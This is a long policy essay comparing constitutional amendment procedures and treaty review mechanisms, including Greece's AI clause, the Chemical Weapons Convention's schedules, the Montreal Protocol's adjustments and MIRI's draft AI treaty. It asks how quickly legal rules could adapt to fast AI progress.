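Critics say the whole revision is partisan. Mareta argues that it writes the programme of the governing party, New Democracy, into the constitution. She points out that only New Democracy, some independents and a member of the right-wing Greek Solution supported it, and she objects to the government's reliance on far-right votes. Her detailed complaints are about tenure and the fiscal rule, which she expects to entrench austerity. Alpha TV reported in June that opposition parties were accusing Mitsotakis of using the revision for electoral gain. In July Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the socialist party PASOK, accused him of "institutional deviation", according to the newspaper Ta Nea.

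Mitsotakis answered on 16 September that he wanted a constitution in step with the times and that the opposition was offering a blind "no", the news site iefimerida reported. His lead legislator on the revision, Evripidis Stylianidis, had defended the AI clause in May, arguing that the technology affects every human right in daily life.

The voting figures support the critics on one point. The AI clause received 161 votes in September and the article on private universities received 160, so members seem to have voted by party on the whole package. If they had judged each text separately, a mild statement that AI should serve society would surely have attracted more support than one of the government's most contested policies. The delay in Greece therefore comes from a quarrel about the government, with very little disagreement about AI. Restricting a revision to technology might speed it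 up, which favours an exceptional clause, though a government could also submit the AI clause by itself.

### How much the amendment rules matter

The United States Constitution is easier to amend than the success rate of proposals suggests, though it is the usual example of a constitution that nobody can change. Albert counts about 12,000 proposals in Congress since the founding and 27 amendments, a success rate of about 0.2 per cent (his essay mistakenly prints 0.002). The rate is misleading because a member of Congress can introduce a proposal with almost no effort, and many reintroduce the same one year after year.

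Albert also divides the Constitution's life into three equal periods and finds 15 amendments in the first, seven in the second and five in the third. The first 15 include the Bill of Rights, ten amendments that the states ratified together in 1791. Without them the counts are five, seven and five, which is not a clear decline. His better evidence is that the only amendment since 1971 is the one on congressional pay, which Congress had proposed in 1789.

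Between 1913 and 1920 the states ratified four amendments under the same written procedure that applies today. Some observers worried that the Constitution had become as easy to change as an ordinary statute, and members of Congress proposed making Article V stricter. Albert attributes today's paralysis to the high thresholds for amendment combined with deep partisan division. He adds that Americans may have stopped trying because they believe amendment is impossible, and that those who revere the Constitution are less willing to support changing it.

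George Tsebelis, the political scientist who wrote *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, is known for his theory of veto players, which explains this sort of variation. A veto player is anyone whose agreement is necessary for a change. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart. A strict procedure adds veto players, but it may not slow change if they all want the same thing. Even when the procedure is lenient, legislators may leave the text alone because they are content with it.

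One of his cases comes close to an experiment, because the amendment rules stayed the same while the Czech Senate's membership changed. After the European Union moved to restrict semi-automatic firearms, Czech politicians proposed a constitutional right to use guns in defence of the state. An amendment needs three-fifths of each chamber, and the proposal fell seven votes short in the Senate, where the Social Democrats had 25 of the 81 seats. Elections in 2018 and 2020 reduced them to three seats, and a second attempt to put gun rights in the constitution passed in 2021.

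Scholars have tried to rank constitutions by how hard they are to amend, mostly from the wording of their amendment rules. Albert reviews the main attempts. Donald Lutz compared 32 constitutions and ranked the United States' as the hardest to amend and New Zealand's as the easiest. Astrid Lorenz compared 39 and ranked Belgium's as the hardest. Arend Lijphart put the United States in the hardest group, along with Germany, Japan and others. These rankings are a poor guide to how often constitutions are actually amended. Japan has never amended its 1947 constitution, while Germany has amended its 1949 constitution more than 60 times.

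In 2015, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton offered a different explanation, arguing that a country's amendment culture explains differences in amendment rates better than the rules do. By amendment culture they meant roughly the extent to which people in a country see amending the constitution as normal. They measured it by the rate at which the country amended its previous constitution. That rate is zero for the United States, because the states never amended the country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation.

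This measure probably does not separate the effects of culture and rules well enough. The Articles of Confederation required the consent of every state, so the absence of amendments may show only that unanimity was hard to get. Albert cites research by Mila Versteeg and Emily Zackin which found that American states amend their constitutions at five times the federal rate, on average. State procedures are generally easier, and state constitutions contain more detail that goes out of date. Americans do not hold completely different attitudes to their state and federal constitutions, so some of the difference must come from the documents themselves. Culture matters, but changing the rules can also affect how often a constitution is amended.

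In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton examined national constitutions since 1789 and put the typical lifespan at only 19 years. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, possibly because amendment relieved pressure that would otherwise have built up until politicians replaced the whole text. The finding supports a flexible ordinary procedure, but it is a correlation across very different countries, and stable countries may find it easier to agree on amendments. The US Constitution is among the most rigid, yet it has outlived nearly all the others, perhaps because courts updated it through interpretation.

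### Slow amendments and fast ones

Amendment procedures with similar written rules can take very different amounts of time. Belgium, like Greece, requires an election between two parliamentary votes. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* describes a reform that Belgium's governing coalition proposed in 1962 to ease tension between Dutch and French speakers. Parliament held the first vote in 1965, but the coalition then lost its two-thirds majority at the election and its new partner opposed the reform, so the second vote never took place. A language dispute at the University of Leuven led to another election in 1968, and the government then spent more than two years finding enough support. Parliament adopted the reform in December 1970, about eight years after it was proposed.

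The Twenty-Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which lowered the voting age to 18, was ratified in 100 days. Congress approved it on 23 March 1971, and the thirty-eighth state ratified it on 1 July. That was remarkably fast for an amendment procedure that Albert considers perhaps the hardest in the world. In December 1970 the Supreme Court had ruled that Congress could lower the voting age for federal elections but not for state ones, so states faced the expense of keeping two electoral rolls for 1972. Members of Congress had been proposing a lower voting age since 1942, 29 years before the amendment was ratified.

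Germany moved even faster in March 2025, when a constitutional amendment took force within about three weeks of being announced. The constitution had strictly limited government borrowing since 2009. On 4 March, nine days after an election, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats announced that they would loosen the limit for defence and create a fund of 500 billion euros for infrastructure. They won over the Greens by reserving 100 billion euros of the fund for climate spending. The Bundestag approved the amendment on 18 March by 512 votes to 206, and the chamber representing the states approved it on 21 March.

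The outgoing Bundestag held the vote. In the newly elected one, due to meet on 25 March, two parties outside the agreement would together have held more than a third of the seats, enough to block an amendment. The Constitutional Court refused to stop the vote. The amendment was legal, but its speed depended on using a parliament that voters had just replaced, and critics of exceptional procedures would find that as worrying as anything an expert panel might do.

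The European Union's change to Article 136 of one of its founding treaties is probably the closest precedent for a special route, and it took more than two years to come into force. During the euro crisis, governments used a "simplified" revision procedure to add a short paragraph confirming that countries using the euro may set up a permanent rescue fund. The procedure lets the leaders of the member states change certain parts of the treaty by unanimous decision without calling a convention, provided they give the Union no new powers. The leaders adopted the decision in March 2011, but every member state still had to approve it. The Czech president refused to sign, and the change came into force only in May 2013, after his successor had taken office.

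The euro countries created the rescue fund by a separate treaty and opened it in October 2012, before the amendment took effect. The simplified amendment procedure was therefore slower than ordinary treaty-making. In November 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the euro countries had been entitled to create the fund without the amendment.

The German and American amendments were fast because the people whose consent was needed already agreed or could be won over with specific concessions. The drafters also knew what they wanted to write. A voting age is a single number, and German politicians had been arguing about the borrowing limit for years. Both countries also had reason to finish before a date known in advance, which was the 1972 election in the United States and the first meeting of the new Bundestag in Germany.

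That last feature gives MacAskill's argument some support, because he wants a declaration partly to give politicians a date to act on, and dates do seem to help. The other features are less encouraging for him, because at the start of an intelligence explosion the parties might have a deadline but no agreed text or long public debate to draw on. The European case had a crisis, a short text and unanimous leaders, and it still took more than two years because the procedure gave every member state a veto. An exceptional clause that shortened the early stages but kept a veto at the end would probably lead to similar delays.

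### Eighteen months and five doublings

Whether an amendment process is too slow depends on how quickly the technology changes. One measure of that pace is an AI model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2 to the power of *t*/3.6 during an amendment that took *t* months. For 18 months, that is five doublings, or a factor of 32. If models had a time horizon of one hour when drafting began, their successors would have a time horizon of 32 hours, most of a working week, when the amendment took effect.

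Greece will take about 18 months if the next parliament finishes in August 2027. The other cases compare as follows, if one applies today's rate of AI progress to each:

| Amendment | Period | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, borrowing limit | March 2025 | 0.7 | 1.1 times |
| US, voting age | March to July 1971 | 3.3 | 1.9 times |
| Chile, neurorights | October 2020 to October 2021 | about 12 | about 10 times |
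| Greece, AI clause | February 2026 to August 2027 (if adopted then) | 18 | 32 times |
| EU, Article 136 | March 2011 to May 2013 | 25 | about 125 times |

The comparison shows that by the final vote, legislators may face technology quite different from what they discussed at the start, but it doesn't show that the text would be 32 times more out of date. Time horizons measure what models can do on certain tasks, which has no fixed relation to whether a constitutional rule is adequate. The requirement that AI serve individual freedom makes as much sense for a model that works alone for a week as for one that works alone for an hour. But a clause that defined dangerous AI by the amount of computation used in training might be obsolete before it came into force.

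The calculation also assumes that the trend continues, which becomes harder to believe over longer periods. Over Greece's five-year waiting period, it gives nearly 17 doublings, or a factor of about 100,000, so a one-hour task would become one of roughly 50 years of full-time work. This should not be treated as a forecast. But even if progress slowed a great deal, the five-year bar on correcting mistakes looks like the weakest part of the Greek system for this purpose. The 18 months matter less, because parliament can pass ordinary laws in the meantime and the second parliament can still adjust the content of the clause.

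Given these numbers, constitutions should contain the principles, which change slowly, and statutes should contain the definitions and thresholds, which a legislature can replace in weeks if it wants to. The defenders of ordinary amendment are largely right about this. Their approach works least well for the hard-wired parts of a constitution, which a statute cannot change, because a new technology might upset the balance between offices within a year or two.

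### Repairing the ordinary procedure

For those parts, the defenders propose making amendment easier in general, for example by dropping the election between two votes, shortening a waiting period or lowering a threshold. The law professor Rosalind Dixon, whom Albert cites, says that the growth from 13 states to 50 has itself made the United States' ratification rule stricter in practice. She estimates that today's equivalent of the original three-quarters would be about 62 per cent, or 31 states instead of 38.

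Reforming the amendment procedure is difficult because legislators have to use the existing procedure to do it. If Albert is right that Americans cannot at present amend their Constitution at all, they cannot amend Article V either. An exceptional clause faces the same obstacle, since it also has to be adopted through the ordinary procedure. Supporters of the clause can reply that parties may agree more easily on a procedure for an uncertain future event than on a rule with known winners and losers. This is plausible, but it would also apply to a general reform of the amendment procedure.

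The two proposals differ more in which provisions they would make easier to change. A general reform would cover everything, including term limits and the independence of courts, so it would help a government that wanted to stay in power as much as one that wanted to regulate AI. An exceptional clause can be confined to a few subjects. But a country could have that restriction without the panel and the trigger, by always allowing an easier procedure for a short list of provisions on technology. Nobody would need to recognise a decisive moment, though the drafters would have to guess in advance which provisions the technology would affect, which may be harder than recognising the moment if the shock is paradigm-level.

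## The case for scheduled review, and the record of treaty conferences

Supporters of scheduled review would reopen the rules every few years, whether or not anything dramatic has happened, so nobody has to declare a shock first. Drafters also don't have to guess which provisions a new technology will upset, because the parties can look at all of them each time. Most of the experience with scheduled review comes from treaties. Constitutions rarely work this way, although New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to call a convention on the state constitution (in 2017 they refused by a large majority).

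*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. Governments would adopt a general convention on aims and principles as soon as possible, add protocols on particular dangers, and improve both gradually. MacAskill would leave most of the drafting until an expert panel says the time has come, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with an imperfect text because they think there is a small chance that dangerous systems will arrive within a few years.

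### How the two layers divide the work

Treaties that plan for change usually do it in two layers. The upper layer is the review conference, where all the parties meet for a few weeks, go through the treaty article by article and try to agree on a final document. In that document they may record how they now interpret the treaty, request reports or set up a working group, but they do not normally amend the treaty. Most review conferences work by consensus, so a decision fails if any party formally objects.

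Delegated updating, the lower layer, covers the parts most likely to go out of date, such as lists of substances, numerical limits and technical definitions. When a state joins the treaty, it consents in advance to changes that the parties or a technical body make by a simpler procedure. Under some treaties, a change counts as approved unless a party objects by a deadline. Under others, a large majority can bind every party. Either way, national parliaments do not have to ratify the treaty again. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would update its computation threshold this way.

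Scheduled review raises a problem of consent, because a state can be bound by a rule that its legislature never saw. American judges have been uneasy about this. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce as law a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol that exempted some uses of a pesticide. The judges thought that allowing an international meeting to make American law would raise serious constitutional questions. The usual answer is to keep the lower layer narrow and technical, but it is hard to decide what counts as technical. For example, lowering a computation threshold by a factor of ten looks like a technical change, but it might put a company out of business.

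### Two treaties whose reviews stalled

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Its Article XII comes close to what a scheduled review of AI rules would need. The parties must hold a conference after five years, or earlier if a majority asks, and the review "shall take into account any new scientific and technological developments", according to *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Governments already had genetic engineering in mind. In 1969 the US Department of Defense told Congress that somebody could probably make a new infectious microorganism within five to ten years, according to The Trench's *‘Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…’* (2021).

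Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) requires only one review conference, but the parties chose to keep holding them. They have never amended the convention, but they have agreed on other measures, which the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018) lists. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year about laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they widened this exchange, which is legally voluntary, and asked a group of experts to look for ways to verify compliance. In 2006 they created the support unit itself, a small secretariat.

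Verification was the most ambitious project to come out of the reviews. Experts identified 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to the sampling of laboratories, and reported in 1993 that some of them would help. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 and collapsed in the summer of 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The review conference that autumn could not agree on a final report and adjourned for a year. The negotiations had also delayed smaller improvements. In 1996 the parties left the information exchange as it was because they expected the protocol to deal with it.

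The parties' fear of reopening the text has been another obstacle. The convention does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, which a 1925 protocol covers. In 1996 Iran, which Iraq had attacked with chemical weapons in the 1980s, proposed adding a ban on use. The Trench reports that the other parties worried one amendment would lead to demands for more, so they recorded a shared understanding that the existing ban covers use.

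Since 2011 the parties have also discussed new science at annual meetings, but they have never agreed to let those meetings make substantive decisions. Only the conference held every five years can do that, and only by consensus, and a later conference can reverse its decisions. The support unit also needs a new mandate every five years. When the 2016 conference ended without a final declaration, the parties had to agree on a new programme of work at a meeting the following year.

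The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents whatever their origin or method of production, so it bans a pathogen designed on a computer just as it bans anthrax. The parties said in 1986 that the text also covered future developments, and they seem to have been right. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the reviews failed to keep up with biology. The convention's main defect is that nobody can check compliance, which the drafters knew in 1971 and nine review conferences have not fixed. That failure is good evidence that regular meetings do not by themselves settle a political disagreement, though we can learn little from it about how reviews deal with scientific surprises.

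The parties are now trying again through a working group on verification, science advice and other matters, which the 2022 conference set up. Its last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that 93.5 per cent of the text was agreed or nearly agreed in August. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that negotiators had made progress on the reporting schedule for a science and technology body but still disagreed about controls on the transfer of biological materials. An earlier bulletin from CBW Events (2026) describes a session in which the United States alone held up wording on how to choose the experts. If the text survives, the treaty may finally get a standing body to consider new science,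 which its members have been supposed to do since 1975, subject to the next review conference in 2027.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties, who review it every five years. Their conferences of 1995, 2000 and 2010 produced decisions that the parties still cite, as Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, notes. The last three ended without agreement, and Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, give the causes:

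- In 2015 the United States would not accept a plan for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East.
- In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.
- In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

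The 2026 conference lasted four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to find a text everyone could accept, but on 22 May he gave up without putting it to a decision. By then the draft had lost passages on AI and related technologies. The first draft had mentioned keeping nuclear weapons under human control and reducing the risks that emerging technologies create for them, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The last draft kept only a reference to discussing the risks and benefits of such technologies. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. Settling the dispute between Iran and the United States would have changed little in this respect, because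 the last draft contained so little on the subject.

The parties could not even agree to improve the way they hold reviews. The draft included a plan for states to question the nuclear powers in person about their national reports, and the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately. Russia, China and Iran blocked this, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next conference is in 2031, so the gap between agreed outcomes will be at least 21 years.

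Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the lesson that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they cannot ignore them. The advice is sensible, but a consensus rule gives no one the power to enforce it. The parties choose the date years ahead, so they may have to meet in the middle of a war that divides them, as they did in 2022 and 2026. A revision that started only when the parties were ready would avoid this, although it might then never start. (The drafters of the UN Charter expected a general review conference within about ten years, and it has never met.)

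The treaty stays in force when a review fails. This limits the damage for a treaty about bombs, whose basic physics has not changed since 1970. It would help less with a treaty on AI, because the old rules might no longer restrain anybody.

### Two treaties that changed their lists and limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also contains three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The parties can update these schedules, but had never done so by 4 March 2018, when attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The attack was illegal under the general ban, but Novichok agents were not on any schedule.

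Article XV of the convention lets the parties change the schedules without a full amendment. A state submits a proposal, and the convention's 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a state objects, the annual conference of all the parties decides, if necessary by a two-thirds vote. An approved change binds every party 180 days after formal notice, without ratification.

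The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to the treaty's schedules of chemicals on 16 October 2018. The council recommended the change on 14 January 2019, the last day allowed. Russia, which had made a rival proposal covering other chemicals, objected, and the matter went to the annual conference. After months of negotiation, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, leaving out one disputed group of chemicals from the Russian list. The new schedules took effect on 7 June 2020.

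The process took 27 months from the attack. Seven months passed before anyone made a proposal, examination and negotiation took about 13, and the waiting period took the last six. If Russia had not objected, the change could have taken effect in about October 2019, a year after the proposal, which is a reasonable measure of the procedure's normal speed. That is faster than Greece's constitutional revision will be, but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

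The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, went further. It originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of certain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The parties did not yet know whether that would be enough, so Article 6 required them to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. Separate panels now cover atmospheric science, health and environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost.

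These panels must report by a set date, and the parties decide how to respond. The panels do not declare that anything has happened. Their first reports, in 1989, showed that the 50 per cent cut in CFC use already agreed would not allow the ozone layer to recover. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992, about five years after agreeing the original cut, they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had longer to comply.

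The parties made these changes by "adjustment". They must try for consensus, but Article 2 allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. An adjustment binds all parties, including any that voted against it, six months after they receive formal notice. It can tighten the limits only on substances that the protocol already controls. Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted adjustments and amendments side by side in 1990 and 1992, which allows a fairly direct comparison:

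| Change | Adopted | In force | Months | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, London adjustments | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 | all parties |
| Montreal Protocol, London amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 | states that ratify |
| Montreal Protocol, Copenhagen adjustments | November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 | all parties |
| Montreal Protocol, Copenhagen amendment | November 1992 | June 1994 | 19 | states that ratify |
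| Montreal Protocol, Kigali amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 26 | states that ratify |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | November 2019 | June 2020 | 6 | all parties |

The dates given for the amendments make ratification look faster than it was, because they show only when enough states had ratified for each amendment to take effect. The United States, for example, did not ratify the Kigali amendment until 2022.

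### Why the second pair moved

A single party can block any substantive decision at the biological and nuclear conferences, while the chemical and ozone treaties allow a vote. Yet the parties adopted the new chemical schedules by consensus, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol have never had to vote on an adjustment. The possibility of a vote probably encouraged the parties to compromise beforehand. In 2019 Russia could expect to lose a vote on the chemical schedules, and by negotiating it got some of the chemicals it had proposed onto the list.

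The Chemical Weapons Convention offers something close to a test. As The Trench explains, the parties can vote at their annual conference, but a report from their five-yearly review conference requires consensus. The November 2018 review failed amid disputes over Syria and Salisbury, and the 2023 review failed too. In 2019, the same states, still divided over Syria and Salisbury, agreed on changes to the treaty's schedules of chemicals at an annual conference.

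The comparison is imperfect because the subjects also differed in scope. A review conference considers the whole convention, including who has broken it, while the 2019 decision concerned four new entries on a list. A narrow proposal gives states less to dispute and makes a refusal harder to explain. Russia, which had already denied using a nerve agent, would have had to argue against listing one.

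The states that had to accept the changes also lost little by doing so. Novichok agents have no significant commercial use, so listing them cost the chemical industry almost nothing. CFCs were valuable, but a small number of companies made most of them, and some of those companies expected to sell the substitutes. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs. A thinner ozone layer also harms every country. The leading AI states differ because each may think it would gain a great deal by staying ahead, and a company that gives up its most advanced model has no equivalent product to sell.

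A majority rule would therefore not have resolved every stalled negotiation. If the other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had outvoted the United States in 2001, it could have left the convention, or stayed and refused the inspectors. Voting works best when the opposing state would rather accept a change than leave the treaty.

The Kigali amendment shows the limit of delegated updating. It restricts hydrofluorocarbons, which industry adopted to replace the chemicals that damage ozone. These warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer, so the parties could not deal with them by adjustment, the treaty's fast procedure. Governments first proposed an amendment in 2009 and did not adopt one until 2016. A paradigm-level shock would presumably change the problem in kind, as hydrofluorocarbons did. Delegated updating can lower a computation threshold when algorithms improve, but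 a new number would not help if dangerous AI no longer needed large training runs. The matter would then go to the layer above, which has done badly in both the nuclear and the biological treaty.

### The revision article in MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, has applied both layers to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it above 10²². An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a Director-General would run it day to day.

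Under Article XIV, on revision, the technical body may change definitions and methods of implementation, including the computation thresholds, but any member of the council can veto a change. The council alone can amend the main text, by consensus. Other parties may submit recommendations, which the council must consider but can reject. Every three years the council must convene a review conference and invite all the parties. The conference assesses how the agreement is working but cannot change it.

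An emergency rule in Article III allows even faster changes. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the thresholds, the size of computing cluster that the agreement covers, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. For example, if someone discovered a training method that made 10²³ FLOP as dangerous as 10²⁴ used to be, the Director-General could lower the limit that day. If China or the United States disagreed, the old limit would return after thirty days. The draft leaves unclear whether the Director-General could then issue the order again.

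Scher and colleagues defend the veto as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. This is a fair point, especially for a treaty shaped by the fear of one irreversible mistake. But the veto can also block the tightening of a limit that has become too loose, and the government most likely to want that is the one whose developers can exploit the limit. The council's veto resembles the NPT's consensus rule, with two parties instead of 191. Two governments can agree faster than 191 can, but their cooperation can also break down more completely.

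They chose three years because AI is prone to rapid shifts, and they add that the period "may need to be further shortened". Three years would be far too long in a treaty that let development continue, because at the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would double ten times in that period, growing by a factor of about 1,000. But the agreement is meant to stop this growth. If it worked, the council would mainly have to watch for better algorithms and evasion, and three years might be adequate.

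The website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, whose authors lead MIRI, has another version of the article that distributes power differently. A majority of the Executive Council can approve changes to definitions, so no single member has a veto once the council has more than two. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties must support considering it. All parties must then accept it, but if the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention also treats silence as acceptance for changes to its schedules. Both versions of the article have a conference every three years.

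| | Report by Scher and colleagues | Book's website |
|---|---|---|
| Changing definitions | technical body, subject to any council member's veto | technical secretariat, with a council majority |
| Amending the main text | consensus of the council | all parties, or no rejection within 90 days |
| Who may propose an amendment | the council (others may recommend) | any party |

The website's version would make details easier to change and fundamentals harder, which is closer to the two treaties that have worked. The report's version suits a paradigm-level shock better, since two governments could rewrite the whole agreement in a day if they agreed. But every other country would be bound by a text it could not influence. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement follows the report's version and describes a council that acts unanimously and can veto the technical body.

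### A shock between two meetings

The most obvious objection to a fixed interval is that a shock can come long before the next conference. If a shock is equally likely at any time, the parties will wait on average half the interval, which is two and a half years under the nuclear and biological treaties and a year and a half under MIRI's draft. Once the conference opens, it may not reach agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and the next review, in May 2005, ended without substantive agreement. Governments dealt with North Korea elsewhere, mostly in the UN Security Council and in six-country talks.

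Scheduled reviews can also be delayed. The COVID-19 pandemic pushed the 2020 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 2021 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention to 2022.

Supporters of scheduled review reply that the parties can always meet early. The four treaties have used this possibility very unevenly.

- **Chemical Weapons Convention.** One party can request a special session if a third of the members support it. Britain and its allies obtained one for 26 and 27 June 2018, less than four months after Salisbury. By 82 votes to 24, the conference gave the convention's permanent organisation the power to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and allowed it to help other states investigate attacks on their own territory.
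- **Biological Weapons Convention.** A majority of parties requested a special conference in 1994, the only one so far. They wanted to discuss the experts' report on verification, which was already a year old, and no sudden event prompted it. The current working group could also send its conclusions to a special conference, under the mandate quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).
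- **Montreal Protocol.** The parties met specially in 2004, after their annual meeting had failed to agree on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. This was unfinished business, and it produced the exemptions over which the American court case arose.
- **Non-Proliferation Treaty.** The parties have never held a review conference early, either after North Korea's withdrawal or after its first nuclear test in 2006.

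So the reply is partly right. The parties to one of the four treaties did respond to a shock within months, and they did more than talk. They could do this because a minority could call the meeting and a majority could make decisions there. Neither rule would have applied to a special session of the NPT's parties, which would probably have repeated the quarrel that prompted it.

Calling a session early also requires someone to judge whether an event is serious enough, which a fixed schedule was meant to avoid. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of the member states in effect make that judgement, so the decision is political and rests with diplomats rather than experts. An unnecessary special session wastes a week in The Hague, but the stakes are lower than in wrongly invoking an exceptional revision clause, because the session follows the ordinary voting rules and makes nothing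 easier to change.

Meeting more often would reduce the need for early sessions. The parties to the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention meet every year and can make decisions there, so after a shock the next meeting is at most about twelve months away. Even that may be a long wait for AI, but small countries already struggle to staff existing meetings. NTI notes that many delegations to the Biological Weapons Convention have too few people to take part equally. If the parties to a treaty met every three months, much of the substantive work would fall to the few governments that can keep experts permanently assigned to the meetings.

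## The case against exceptional routes, and the record of emergency powers

Opponents of exceptional routes accept meeting early, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did in 2018, but object to making a constitution easier to change after something alarming has happened. They think it should be hardest to change at that time, because frightened people accept terms they would normally refuse, and whoever can declare the exception can then rewrite the rules. The German jurist Carl Schmitt began a 1922 book by defining the sovereign as the person who decides on the exception. Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, approved of such a power, but opponents of an exceptional clause read his definition as a warning.

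Huber, in *Strengthening State Constitutions*, makes a milder version of the argument about the American states, which amend their constitutions far more often than the country amends its own. He looks at state amendments that grew out of national turmoil and wants procedures strict enough to "temper such reactionism".

### Ulysses and his crew

The best-known image for this position comes from the philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will lure him to his death, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. Elster called this precommitment, in which someone who expects to lose his judgement limits his future actions beforehand. Citizens can likewise foresee that after an attack or a disaster they will want to give the government powers they now think dangerous. So they make constitutional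 change slow, to give fear time to pass, and require a large majority, so that frightened people cannot change the constitution without persuading some calmer ones.

Vile (1985), in *Amending Process*, describes how the American founders meant the Constitution to make people take "a sober second look" before changing it. He also quotes Madison's claim that Article V guards against "extreme facility" in amendment. Madison added that it guards equally against extreme difficulty, which might perpetuate the Constitution's faults, so his argument only partly supports the case against exceptional routes.

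Elster himself came to doubt the comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argued that constitution-makers seldom bind themselves and mostly bind other people, such as their opponents and later generations. A society also has nothing outside itself to bind it. And founders often write constitutions during an upheaval, when they may be the ones acting from passion. An American example illustrates the first doubt. In 1871 Senator John Stockton of New Jersey, opposing a bill to protect Black citizens from the Ku Klux Klan, described constitutions as chains that people put on while sane so that they will not kill themselves in a frenzy.

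These doubts weaken the claim that an old text deserves deference because calm people wrote it. They do less to weaken the practical argument that delay and large majorities make panic harder to exploit. Supporters of an exceptional clause can also use the Ulysses image, since their clause is a precommitment too, like an order to untie him if the ship starts to sink. Such a clause is sensible, provided that whoever decides whether there is an emergency is not subject to the pressures that the ordinary amendment rules guard against.

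### Amendment as a weapon

Opponents worry that leaders will deliberately abuse exceptional routes, as well as use them in panic. *Abusive Constitutionalism* (Landau 2013) uses Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela as examples of how would-be autocrats weaken democracy by amending or replacing constitutions. Military coups have become less common, so these leaders use legal changes to make themselves hard to remove and to disable the courts that might stop them. Elections continue, but the opposition has much less chance of winning. In a later restatement, Landau and a co-author define the target as the "minimum core" of democracy: free and fair elections, political rights and basic checks on power.

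In 1999 President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela called an elected assembly to replace the constitution, although the existing one did not provide for such a body. His supporters won more than 90 per cent of the seats, and the assembly soon declared a judicial emergency and began dismissing judges. In *Putting "Abusive Constitutionalism" and Populism in Perspective*, Braver (2018) criticises Landau's approach but accepts his diagnosis.

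A special safeguard offers little protection if the ordinary amendment procedure can remove it, as happened in Hungary. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 with about 53 per cent of the vote. The existing constitution required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new one, but it also let two-thirds amend any provision, including that requirement. The new majority removed the four-fifths rule and adopted its own constitution the following year.

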